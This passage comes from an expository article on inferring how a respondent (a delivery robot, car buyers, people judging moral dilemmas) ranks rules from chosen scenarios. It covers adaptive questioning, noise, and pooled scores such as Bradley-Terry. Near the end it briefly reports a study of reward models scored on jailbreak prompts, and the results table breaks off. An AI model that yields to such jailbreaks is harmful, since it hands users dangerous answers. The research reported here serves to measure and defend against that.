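Gupta checked all 1.34 trillion partial rankings of 14 items and found that the conjecture holds for lists of up to that length, which covers lists of realistic length. In exactly 128 of these rankings, the best question is guaranteed to eliminate only a third of the orderings. All 128 consist of single items stacked above or below copies of the pattern in the robot's fourth question, where two items are in order and a third could go anywhere. In every other case with up to 14 items, the best question is guaranteed to eliminate at least 34.9% of the orderings.

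Gupta also verified a stronger statement, the Gold Partition Conjecture, for lists of the same length. Under this conjecture, the observer can choose two comparisons in advance so that, whatever the answers, the number of orderings left after the first plus the number left after the second is at most the number at the start. The total number of questions needed is therefore at most 1.44 times the lower bound. If 1,000 orderings of a list of up to 14 rules remain, 14 well-chosen questions are always enough to find the right one, and no plan can guarantee finding it in fewer than 10.

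### Cutting the region of possible weights

The same loop works for a robot that weighs its rules. Each answer now shows which side of a plane the true weights are on, so the observer looks for a scenario whose plane splits the remaining region as evenly as possible.

When rules can only be kept or broken, the four rules' possible weights fall into 336 regions that choices can distinguish. Eight answers can separate only 256 regions, so the observer needs at least nine questions. Nine are also enough. Up to five put the weights in order, which leaves 14 regions. If the order is P, R, G, T, up to four more questions identify the region:

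1. Pose R against G and T.
2. Pose P against R and T.
3. If the robot protected P in step 2, pose P against R and G. If it didn't, pose P and T against R and G.
4. If the robot protected P in steps 2 and 3, pose P against R, G and T. If it protected P only in step 2, pose P and T against R and G. If it protected neither R in step 1 nor P in step 2, pose P against G and T. In the remaining case, no further question is needed.

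A robot with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 protects the higher rule all four times. The plan needs fewer questions because some answers imply others. For example, if P outweighs R and T together, it also outweighs G and T together, because G weighs less than R.

When violations are graded, the observer can place the plane almost anywhere. With four weights that sum to one, the possible weights form a three-dimensional body, and finding a plane that exactly halves it may take a lot of computation. A plane through the body's centre of mass is nearly as good. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that such a plane leaves at least 42% of the volume on each side in three dimensions, and at least 37% in any number of dimensions. Aires and colleagues use the same kind of inequality for orderings.

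The observer puts the plane through the centre of the remaining weights by posing a scenario in which a robot with the average of those weights would be indifferent between the two options. If the average weight is 0.3 for an excursion on to the roadway and 0.03 for a minute's delay, the robot should have to choose between one excursion and a ten-minute detour.

Many planes pass through the centre, and planes with equal scores can differ in practical value. Suppose the observer knows that going onto the roadway is as bad as a delay of between 8 and 16 minutes, and that scratching a parcel is as bad as a delay of between 2 and 2.5 minutes. Halving either range gains one bit. Halving the first is more useful, though, because many detours the robot may meet take between 8 and 16 minutes, while the second range is only half a minute wide. Expected information gain doesn't measure this difference,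 so an observer who wants to predict particular decisions should score scenarios by how much they improve those predictions.

### Layouts that offer several routes

Each question so far has had two options, but a street layout can offer more. If there are four routes, each breaking a different rule and no other, the robot's choice reduces the 24 possible orderings to six, a gain of 2 bits. The robot chooses the route that makes it late, so T ranks last.

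The next layout offers three routes, which break P, R or G, and it must not include a route that only makes the robot late. The robot damages the goods, so G comes third, and a final scenario sets P against R. Three layouts replace the five questions of the tree. Three is the minimum when each layout has at most four routes, because two such choices have only 16 possible outcomes. The saving grows with longer lists. Ten rules take nine layouts, though the first needs ten separate routes.

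Layouts can also help measure weights faster. In the detour series, it took four questions to place the ratio of R's weight to T's between 10 and 11. Two layouts with four routes each can narrow the ratio to the same range.

| Times the route crosses the roadway | Minutes late, first layout | The robot takes it if the ratio is | Minutes late, second layout | The robot takes it if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
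| 3 | 0 | below 4 | 0 | below 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 to 8 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 to 12 | 19 | 10 to 11 |
| 0 | 24 | above 12 | 30 | above 11 |

With a true ratio of 10.7, the robot crosses once in both layouts. The observer chooses the second set of delays only after seeing that the ratio lies between 8 and 12, much as Amin and Singh's program chose each maze based on earlier answers.

### Adaptive questions for car buyers

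*Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2011) applied the loop to people. It concerns non-compensatory rules, under which no amount of one feature makes up for the lack of another. For example, a buyer might consider only Toyota crossovers and reject every other car regardless of price or engine. Respondents see one car at a time and say whether they would consider it.

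A yes shows that every feature of the car is acceptable, while a no shows only that at least one isn't. Most people would reject most cars, so the first few questions would reveal very little if they were chosen without knowing anything about the respondent. Dzyabura and Hauser therefore begin by asking each respondent to put together a car they would consider. The program then chooses each car to minimize the expected entropy after the answer, which is the same as maximizing the expected information gain.

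Their largest test had 53 feature levels, such as brands, body styles and price bands, and so about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of acceptable features. The program can't keep a probability for each set, so it keeps one for each feature level and treats these probabilities as independent. It also can't score all 357,210 possible cars while the respondent waits, so it scores only the 1,000 for which the respondent's answer is closest to even odds, which takes less than a second.

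The program looks only one question ahead. Dzyabura and Hauser also tried looking two ahead in a smaller problem with 256 possible cars. This took more than 13 minutes per question and barely improved the results.

In simulations with 16 feature levels, the opening question supplied 4 of the 16 bits needed, so a perfect method would need 12 more questions. The program took about 13 on average. After nine questions, it had removed roughly three quarters of the uncertainty, as much as a balanced fixed set of 32 questions. Reaching the same point took 38 questions when they were chosen in proportion to market share, or 30 when these also followed the opening question, so most of the saving came from adapting the questions. But when respondents wrongly rejected 5% of acceptable cars and sometimes accepted unacceptable ones, 13 adaptive questions removed only 55.5% of the uncertainty.

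A 2009 survey for an American carmaker tested the program with 872 people. Each person judged 29 cars, about half chosen by the program and half at random in proportion to market share, and then judged another 29 to check the predictions. The table shows how often each combination of questions and model predicted the later judgments correctly.

| Questions used | Non-compensatory model | Weighted model |
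|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 84.8% | 59.4% |
| Chosen by market share | 82.7% | 80.6% |

The adaptive questions did best, but the margin looks small given that predicting people would reject every car scored 82.0%. Dzyabura and Hauser prefer a measure that gives no credit for such a prediction. On that measure, the error was 0.475 for adaptive questions and 0.512 for market-based ones, compared with about 0.56 for predictions that ignore the cars' features.

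The weighted model did far worse on the adaptive questions than on the market-based ones. The program had chosen the adaptive questions to separate one non-compensatory rule from another, and their answers give little information about weights. The choice of questions also affects what the survey shows about the buyers. On all 29 questions, the non-compensatory model had the smaller error (0.451 against 0.560), which Dzyabura and Hauser interpret as evidence that people use such rules. On the market-based questions alone, which favour neither model, both had an error of 0.512. This comparison would be impossible if the program had chosen every question.

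The survey doesn't reveal any buyer's order of priorities, because someone who checks the brand first and then the body style ends up considering the same cars as someone who checks the body style first. An observer who showed the delivery robot one trip at a time and asked whether the trip was acceptable would have the same problem. The answers might show that the robot refuses both to touch pedestrians and to use the roadway, but not which it would do if it had to do one of them. To learn that, the observer needs scenarios with at least two options.

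### Language models that choose their own probes

A language model could also act as the observer and decide what to ask. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill. A model takes a role such as production supervisor and must choose among four actions of increasing strength, according to a rule it can't see. Before choosing, it can make up its own cases and learn how well each action would do in them.

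The hidden rule takes one of four forms. One is a strict priority order, in which three relevant measurements are checked in a fixed order and the first that is clearly above or below its threshold decides. The model receives eight measurements, five of them irrelevant, but not the form of the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without warning, with one measurement replacing another and the effect of a third reversing.

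The 256 tests are divided equally among the four forms, so 64 involve a priority order. The scores measure only the quality of the model's decisions, whether it identifies the relevant measurements, and whether it notices what changed. None shows whether the model recovered the order, and a model could name all three measurements correctly but rank them wrongly. The main results also combine all four forms. The benchmark therefore measures the search for a hidden priority order only indirectly.

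The combined results suggest that the eight models tested have difficulty choosing informative cases. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried the most cases, an average of 113 per test, but scored only 53. When Wang and colleagues required the models to try more cases, the average number rose by more than half, but the scores didn't improve. When they let the models keep a record of past decisions and results, most scores rose substantially.

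Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the cases probably matters more than their number, though they didn't measure quality directly. Expected information gain would measure it. In the tests with a priority order, a program could calculate the expected gain in bits from each case at the time the model chose it, and compare that with the gain from the best case available.

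## Noisy, changing and wrongly modelled respondents

The question tree finds the robot's ordering in four answers, but only if all four are right. A tired person or a robot with a faulty sensor will sometimes pick the option they rank lower. Other respondents change their priorities partway through, or never had the kind of ranking the observer is trying to fit.

### One wrong answer

Suppose the robot gets the first question, P against R, wrong and brushes against a pedestrian to stay off the roadway. The observer deletes the 12 orderings that put P above R, including the true one. The robot then correctly shows that G ranks above T, R above G and P above G, and the tree ends at R, P, G, T. The four answers are consistent, so the observer can't detect the error from them. A robot that errs on 15% of questions has only a 52% chance of answering all four correctly.

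The observer can avoid this by making an ordering less probable instead of deleting it. After each answer, the observer multiplies each ordering's probability by 0.85 if the ordering predicted the answer and by 0.15 if it didn't, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. These updated probabilities are called the posterior. One answer favours the orderings that predicted it by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Two agreeing answers to the same scenario favour them by about 32 to 1, and two conflicting answers cancel out.

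After the four answers above, the ordering R, P, G, T has a probability of about 42% and the true order about 7%, so the observer knows it is too early to stop. If the observer poses P against R again and the robot answers correctly, the two orderings become equally probable. Another correct answer makes the true order 5.7 times as probable as the other.

This protection takes more questions. At a 15% error rate, even a question that splits the orderings evenly yields only 0.39 bits of information instead of 1. Fully determining how four rules are ranked would take at least 12 answers, compared with five from a robot that never errs.

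The odds also hold only if mistakes are independent. If the robot's camera misses a dark coat every time, repeating the scenario produces the same wrong answer and makes the observer more confident in it. Using a lighter-coloured coat would help more than repeating the scenario.

### How often people contradict themselves

An error rate of 15% is realistic for people. In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between two options, such as political candidates, that differ on several randomly assigned attributes. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint surveys and repeated the first question a few moments later with the options swapped left to right. On average, people chose the same option only 77% of the time. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated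 question.

If a person errs with probability τ, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1−τ)² + τ², so τ = (1 − √(2·agreement − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 75% implies an error rate of about 15% per answer. This is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because a single mistake in either answer makes the pair disagree.

Random errors pull every result towards an even split. The true share who prefer an option is

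(observed share − τ)/(1 − 2τ).

If 70% of answers favour keeping the robot off the roadway and the error rate τ is 15%, the true share is about 79%. Correcting for errors can also reverse comparisons between groups. Suppose 65% of answers favour an option in a group with a 5% error rate, and 62% favour it in a group with a 20% error rate. The corrected shares are 67% and 70%. When Clayton and colleagues corrected the differences between groups in the eight surveys, about 5% of them changed sign.

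Moral choices show similar instability. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs recurred throughout. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but around 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the larger of the two studies, unusual answers to the controversial pairs took longer on average.

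The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. More than half of this disagreement could have come from fitting each model to just 60 answers, rather than from changes in people's priorities. When the researchers simulated respondents who applied one strict ordering without error, models of the same respondent still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

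Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of the same task and found that they changed their answers to repeated scenarios about 6% to 20% of the time. People whose answers were relatively steady tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions and give more weight to the one they considered most important. They may have settled their views or become tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Either way, an observer could mistake this shift for evidence that they had a strict ordering all along.

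Another 153 participants gave unsteady answers and also changed how much weight they gave different features. Models trained on a participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. A model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate for this group as participants answered more questions.

### Informative scenarios and close calls

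When the observer is measuring weights, the most informative questions get closer and closer to the respondent's point of indifference, where mistakes are more likely.

The detour series shows the problem. The robot treats an excursion on to the roadway as equal to 10.7 minutes of delay. Suppose its errors follow a logistic curve, a common assumption in models of choice:

chance of a wrong answer = 1/(1 + e^gap),

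where the gap is the difference between the two options' penalties, measured here in minutes of delay.

| Detour offered | Gap in minutes | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2.7 | 6% |
| 12 minutes | 1.3 | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 | 33% |
| 11 minutes | 0.3 | 43% |

The robot has only a 28% chance of answering all four correctly, and the last answer is not much better than a coin toss.

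Evidence from people is mixed on whether the reliability of answers depends on the options shown. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's fitted weights to score the two patients, and found that answers to controversial pairs were steadier when the scores were further apart. Clayton and colleagues found almost no link between reliability and the options shown. They tested 48 pairings of news articles on two samples, and the pairings that caused the most contradictions in one sample were not reliably the same in the other.

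These results can be reconciled. Clayton and colleagues averaged over everyone who saw a pairing, and a choice that is close for one person may be easy for another. Boerstler and colleagues measured closeness separately for each person, which is more relevant when an observer tailors questions to one respondent.

A question is informative when different candidate orderings make different answers very likely. Such a question can be easy for the robot: P against R splits the 24 orderings evenly at the start, but a robot that ranks P far above R will rarely get it wrong. If every ordering gives both answers a 50% chance, the observer can't predict the answer and learns nothing from it. Expected information gain accounts for this if the calculation includes the error model, but choosing the question with the most uncertain answer does not.

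### Active learning against random questions

Active learning means choosing each question based on the answers so far. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated respondents to test when this is better than choosing questions at random. The kidney data partly motivated the study.

Each simulated respondent compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features. Most gave every feature a random weight between −1 and 1 and chose the case with the higher weighted total. After 5 to 50 comparisons, a program fitted weights to the answers and used those weights to predict the respondent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The results are averages over 50 respondents.

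Two active methods of choosing questions led to better predictions than random questions did, as long as the respondent's preferences stayed the same. The version-space method selects the pair closest to a tie under the current estimates, while the Bayesian method selects the pair with the highest expected information gain.

**Changing preferences.** The respondents then changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some dropped every feature but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. When respondents kept only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within another 10 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of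 the test, and sometimes did worse. Active methods choose questions to refine what earlier answers suggested, and those answers reflected priorities the respondent no longer had.

In another set of tests, the program used the wrong kind of model: it fitted weights, but the respondents decided differently. Some used a short series of if-then rules. For these respondents, active questions did no better than random ones when there were few features, and the Bayesian method had only a slight advantage after 30 comparisons when there were many. Other respondents gave a feature more or less weight depending on another feature, or used features that the program couldn't see. Active learning still helped when there were few such complications, but its advantage shrank as their number grew. The delivery robot could introduce either complication by ranking the goods above punctuality only while it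 is on the pavement, or by following an unlisted rule about saving its battery.

**Noise.** Keswani and colleagues simulated two kinds. In response noise, the respondent works out the difference between the two totals correctly, and a random amount is then added to it:

choose x over y if u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where u is the weighted total and ε is the random amount. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even when this noise was large. The version-space method kept its advantage only when the noise was small, probably because it seeks out close calls, where response noise does the most damage.

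With preference noise, the respondent uses slightly different weights for each question. Neither active method did better than random questions at almost any level of this noise. The observer can overcome response noise by increasing the difference between the options, but with preference noise this also increases the random part. If the robot's weight for a minute of delay varies from question to question, doubling the detour doubles the effect of that variation.

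Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving more weight to recent ones, but this helps only if the observer has reason to expect a change. They also say that the comparison needs to be repeated with people. The 2025 kidney study did not do this, because all its participants answered random or fixed questions. Dzyabura and Hauser's survey of car buyers found that adaptive questions had a small advantage over others, but it concerned purchases rather than moral choices.

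### False corrections to a proposed ranking

An observer could propose a complete ranking and ask the respondent to correct it, instead of posing dilemmas. Alon, Moran and Moran study this procedure in *Sorting from Counterexamples*. In each round, the respondent either confirms the ranking or names two items that are in the wrong order. Up to k of these corrections may be false. The observer doesn't know k, and the false corrections may come at the worst possible moments.

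Alon and colleagues prove that for n items, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

n log n + nk.

The first term is the number of rounds that sorting usually takes. The second means that each false correction adds rounds in proportion to the length of the list, so a mistake adds more rounds with the 19 rules of *ScenicRules* than with the robot's four.

Many of these rounds are needed because the observer must propose a real ranking each time. If the observer could predict each pair separately, a simple vote among the candidate rankings would need only about n log n + k rounds. But such a vote can put R above G, G above T and T above R, which is not a ranking.

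Their method avoids these cycles by giving every item a position between 0 and 1. Each ranking of n items then corresponds to a region of an n-dimensional cube, and the observer proposes the ranking whose region contains the centre of mass. A correction reduces the weight of the points that contradict it but never to zero, so a false correction can't eliminate the true ranking. But it can reduce the true ranking's weight so much that the number of true corrections needed to make up for it is proportional to n.

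### Groups whose members disagree

A group may have no single ordering even if each of its members does. Suppose three people rank the robot's lower rules R, G, T; G, T, R; and T, R, G. Two of the three put R above G, two put G above T, and two put T above R, so the majority's preferences are circular even though nobody made a mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in the eighteenth century.

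An observer who treats the group as one noisy respondent will mistake such disagreement for error. Suppose 60 of 100 people put R above T and 40 put T above R. If the observer assumes a single ordering and a 15% error rate, the 20 extra answers favour R by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The observer is then almost certain that R ranks above T, even though 40% of the group puts T first.

Asking each person the same question more than once helps separate disagreement between people from error. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this for rankings of AI models by their average value to users. They assume that a person's chance of choosing an option rises along a logistic curve with the strength of their preference for it.

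The same reasoning applies if 100 people judge whether the robot should wait at the barrier or go round by the roadway. Suppose 70 favour waiting with a strength of 0.4, and 30 favour the roadway with a strength of 1. If the logistic curve multiplies these strengths by 5, the first group chooses waiting 88% of the time and the second almost never does. About 62% of answers favour waiting, but the average strength slightly favours the roadway, since 0.7 × 0.4 is less than 0.3 × 1.

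A different group could produce 62% if every member slightly favoured waiting but wavered a lot. In that group, the average strength favours waiting. An observer who gets one answer per person can't tell the two groups apart, however many people take part. If each person answers twice, people in the first group give the same answer both times about 85% of the time, compared with only 53% in the second.

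Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two options. A simple method that estimates each person's preference and averages the results needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. They also give a randomized method that uses a constant number of repeats on average but occasionally needs more. Even a few repeats can be hard to obtain. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of AI responses, had fewer than three votes per user. Aiyer and Shao also assume that repeated answers are independent, which would be false if people remembered their first answer and copied it.

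### Priorities that shift with the situation

Driving data show how hard it is to separate error, disagreement and context. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou and colleagues had 65 experienced drivers compare pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic scenario. The drivers made 40,560 judgments, about 24 for each of the 1,682 pairs, and the researchers combined these into one preferred drive per pair. More than 90% of the judgments on a pair favoured the same drive in 763 cases, but the split was 60 to 40 or closer in 180.

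The median driver agreed with the combined preferences 84.1% of the time. The remaining 16% includes real differences of opinion, so it is not a pure error rate. Some of it is probably error, since the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

The experts' rulebook matched the combined preferences on 78.9% of the pairs that it could decide, only about five points below the median driver. Chang and colleagues' own fixed rulebook, which ranks groups of related rules, matched about 81%. They then kept safety-critical rules at the top but let a program reorder the other four groups to fit the preferences in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups, and to 86% when it could swap any two.

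Chang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is plausible, but the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. For each scenario, the program could choose among 24 orderings and had an average of only 18 pairs to fit. The five-point gain is about 84 more correct pairs across 92 scenarios, or less than one per scenario. Chang and colleagues do not describe testing the tuned rulebooks on pairs the program had not used, so some of the gain may come from fitting noise.

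The ranking of the rules may change with the scenario. In one example, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Under the fixed rulebook, the car should make an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to give them more room, but most of the human judges preferred it to hold its course. The program accounted for this by ranking predictable driving above keeping a safe distance in that scenario.

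Chang and colleagues point out that the judges may instead have cared about who was responsible, since it was the pedestrians who had come too close. In that case, the rule measures violations in the wrong way. If it counted only the distance that the car itself had failed to keep, the original ranking might fit this scenario.

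## How the generator's distribution decides the inferred priorities

An observer can infer the wrong ranking from a respondent's answers even when the respondent follows a strict ordering consistently and without error. This can happen when the mix of scenarios is uneven and the method reduces the answers to one number per rule.

### A reversal in 100 scenarios

Suppose, for this example only, that the delivery robot's true order is P, G, R and that punctuality is never at stake. A generator produces 100 scenarios. In 80 of them, the robot can either brake so hard that it damages the goods or swerve onto the roadway and hit a pedestrian. In the other 20, it can either use the roadway to get round a barrier or drive over cobbles and damage the goods.

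| Scenarios | One option breaks | The other option breaks | The robot protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | G | P and R | P and R |
| 20 | R | G | G |

A rule's win rate is the share of scenarios in which the robot protects it, counting only those where the two options differ on that rule. P wins 80 out of 80, R wins 80 out of 100, and G wins 20 out of 100. An observer who ranks the rules by win rate would put R far above G. Yet the robot chose G over R in all 20 scenarios where only those two rules conflicted. R won the other 80 only because P was on the same side.

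The 80% and 20% win rates only reflect the generator's settings. If the generator had produced 20 scenarios of the first type and 80 of the second, the same robot would have had a win rate of 20% for R and 80% for G.

Fitting a strict ordering to all 100 answers recovers the true order. The first type of scenario shows that P or R ranks above G, and the second shows that G ranks above R. P must therefore rank above G, so only the order P, G, R fits. This method treats each answer as a constraint on the ordering, so it doesn't matter whether the generator produced a scenario once or 80 times.

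But the second type must occur at least once. Without those 20 scenarios, four of the six possible orderings fit equally well: P, G, R; P, R, G; R, P, G; and R, G, P. A learner that must report one ordering then falls back on a default.

| Learner | Default where the answers are silent | Result for R and G |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Martignon's procedure, with ties broken alphabetically | G comes before R | G above R |
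| The same procedure, with ties broken by the makers' list (P, R, G, T) | R comes before G | R above G |
| Constraint demotion | Rules stay level until an answer separates them | R above G |
| Updating from equal probabilities | Every ordering starts equally likely | 75% for R above G |

Only the alphabetical default happens to be right. Thousands more scenarios of the first type would not change any of these results.

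### Five routes to a wrong ranking

A missing conflict, which the learner's default fills in, is one of five routes by which a generator can decide the ranking.

Rules that always appear together also affect the inferred priorities. P and R have identical records in the first 80 scenarios, so those answers can't show which of the two the robot was protecting. A method that fits an ordering needs only a few scenarios that separate P from R to resolve this. A win rate still credits R with P's wins, so adding more of these scenarios reduces the error but never removes it.

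Win rates can mislead an observer when rules face unequal opponents, even if every scenario sets one rule against one other. Suppose the robot has its usual order, P, R, G, T, and the generator produces 80 scenarios with P against R, 80 with G against T, and 10 with R against G. R loses to P 80 times and beats G 10 times, so its win rate is 11%. G beats T 80 times and loses to R 10 times, so its win rate is 89%. G looks much more important than R because most of its scenarios set it against the weakest rule, while most of R's set it against the strongest. Here too, fitting a strict ordering to the answers gives the correct order, since the scenarios cover all three pairs of neighbouring rules.

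Unequal severity matters if the robot weighs its rules against each other. In the earlier detour series, the robot treated going onto the roadway as equal to 10.7 minutes of delay. If a generator offers detours of 1 to 10 minutes, R beats T every time. If the detours run from 1 to 20 minutes in equal numbers, R wins half the scenarios and appears to rank equally with T, and if they run from 1 to 40 minutes, R wins only a quarter. A robot that ranked R strictly above T would take every detour, so severity would not affect its record.

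The generator can hide a rule by never offering an option that follows it. Suppose the robot has a fifth rule, to call a human operator before breaking any of the others. If no scenario offers the call, every option breaks this rule, so it never affects the robot's choice. The observer may rank the other four rules correctly and never discover the fifth, even if the robot ranks it first.

### What each pooled score averages over

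The win rate is the simplest pooled score, and the other common ones also depend on the mix of scenarios.

Elo ratings come from chess. For dilemmas, each scenario becomes a set of matches between the rules on one side and the rules on the other. The ratings predict each match by the formula

chance that a beats b = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of b − rating of a)/400)).

After each match, the winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points and the loser loses the same number, where K sets the step size. Recent matches therefore count most. If every rule starts with the same rating and K is 32, G finishes the 100-scenario example about 180 points above R when the direct conflicts come last, and several hundred points below R when they come first. Averaging over many random sequences removes the effect of order, but the ratings still depend on which rules were matched and how often.

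The Bradley-Terry model uses the same type of curve but fits all the matches at once. It gives each rule a score u, with

chance that a beats b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The best-fitting scores make each rule's expected number of wins equal its actual number, given how often it met each opponent. The scenario distribution affects the scores by determining how often each pair of rules meets. In the example, R met G 100 times and won 80 of those matches, so the model gives R an 80% chance of beating G, even though the robot never chose R over G when only those two were at stake.

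Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of a rule's opponents, since beating a strong rule raises a score more than beating a weak one. This can correct the order of R and G in the example with unequal opponents. But error-free answers push the scores towards infinity, so programs usually add a penalty on large scores. A heavy penalty makes the scores roughly proportional to wins minus losses, which puts G back above R.

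Researchers who run conjoint surveys use a different measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one of its features changes and everything else stays the same:

AMCE = Σ (chance with the feature − chance without it) × Pr(everything else).

The sum runs over all combinations of the other features, including the rival option's, and Pr is how often the design produces each combination.

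For dilemmas, the feature can be whether an option keeps a given rule. If each option keeps or breaks each of the robot's four rules at random, with even odds, and the robot tosses a coin when the options are identical, the AMCEs are 0.5 for P, 0.25 for R, 0.125 for G and 0.0625 for T. The robot has no weights, although these numbers look like them. Keeping R matters only when the options are level on P, which happens half the time. If the generator made the options differ on P in 90% of scenarios, the AMCE for R would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 with no change in the robot. A small AMCE may mean that a rule ranks low, or only that the options usually differ on a higher rule.

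### Women candidates and the mix of profiles

The best evidence that the choice of distribution matters in practice comes from political science. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies published in the field's journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used a uniform distribution, in which every combination of features is equally likely. They then reanalysed a 2019 survey by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each chose one candidate from each of ten pairs of imaginary candidates with 13 features.

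A uniform distribution produces some unusual politicians. Two thirds of the survey's hypothetical Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore recalculated the effect of a candidate being a woman, using the features of actual members of Congress.

| Mix of profiles | Effect of being a woman on a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen |
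|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.09 percentage points |
| Republican legislators | −1.98 percentage points |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 percentage points |

The original survey used a uniform mix of candidate profiles and seemed to show that voters in congressional elections were indifferent to gender. With realistic profiles, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republican candidates and a clear advantage for Democratic ones. The uniform mix hid both effects. Party alone explained less than 20% of the difference between the uniform and Democratic results. The rest came from smaller contributions by many other features, such as the candidate's position on military spending.

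De la Cuesta and colleagues demonstrated this distortion, but they did not run a new survey to get the realistic figures. They fitted a model to the original answers and used it to simulate surveys with realistic profiles. Their alternative method, which adjusts the original data directly, gave similar estimates with much wider margins of error.

The gap between two AMCEs depends on how far the distributions differ, multiplied by how much the feature's effect varies with the other features. The mix made little difference for presidential candidates because being a woman lowered a candidate's chances by about the same amount whatever the rest of the profile. Strict orderings are at the opposite extreme, since a rule has no effect whenever a higher rule decides. The mix is therefore likely to matter a great deal when pooled scores are used to study a respondent who ranks rules this way.

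### Reweighting and its limits

The remedy is to choose a target distribution and weight each answer by how common its scenario is in the target, relative to how common it was in the survey. (A further factor allows for how often the feature of interest itself appeared.)

Suppose 40% of the conflicts in a town are of the first type in the 100-scenario example and 60% are of the second. Each of the 80 answers to the first type then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each of the 20 answers to the second gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The win rates become 40% for R and 60% for G, so G ranks above R.

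Unequal weights reduce the amount of information. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here gives 100²/200 = 50. The observer has 100 answers but only the precision of 50. Reweighting also cannot supply a missing conflict, because the weight would require dividing by zero.

It is more efficient to build the target distribution into the design. Of the three ways de la Cuesta and colleagues offer to do this, the first draws complete profiles from the target. The second needs only the frequency of each feature and draws the features independently, but it assumes that no effect depends on a combination of three or more features. A robot with a strict ordering violates this assumption. If the options in a town tie on both P and R half the time and on neither the other half, G decides half the choices in which it is at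 stake. If P and R were drawn independently, G would decide only a quarter of them.

The third design draws the features of interest evenly and everything else from the target distribution. A dilemma designer could use it to pose every pair of rules equally often, while taking the weather, pavement width and parcel value from the town's records.

### Hidden context and Borda counts

Bradley-Terry fits are also the usual way to turn people's comparisons into a training signal for language models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how these fits behave when there is hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. It proves that, with unlimited answers and evenly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning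 against the others, with every opponent counted equally.

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank the robot's lower rules in the order R, G, T, and the other 40 rank them G, T, R. R wins 60% of the answers against both G and T, so it averages 60%. G wins 40% against R and 100% against T, so it averages 70%. If the generator poses the three pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry therefore ranks G first, even though a majority ranks R above both G and T.

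The theorem assumes that the generator draws each pair equally often, and the result can change if it doesn't. If the generator poses G against T only once for every ten times it poses each of the other two pairs, G loses most of its easy wins and Bradley-Terry puts R first. The people and their answers to each question are the same in both cases.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such departures can be common. Its language model predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. A truthful judge sees two possible outcomes and picks the one closer to what actually happened, so the real outcome is the hidden context. The pairs were drawn unevenly, mostly from outcomes the model already considered likely. In 107 of 153 test conditions, the best possible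 Bradley-Terry scores ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count.

That study concerns physical outcomes rather than moral choices, and the count doesn't show how large the differences in ranking were. But when Shi and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with a model that included the judge's rule for choosing between outcomes, its predictions from the same comparisons stayed accurate. Likewise, the strict ordering succeeded in the 100-scenario example because it represented how the robot chose.

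Siththaranjan and colleagues also give evidence from real training data. Half the comparisons in the data asked which chatbot response was more helpful, and half asked which was less harmful. They trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both halves. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

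| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
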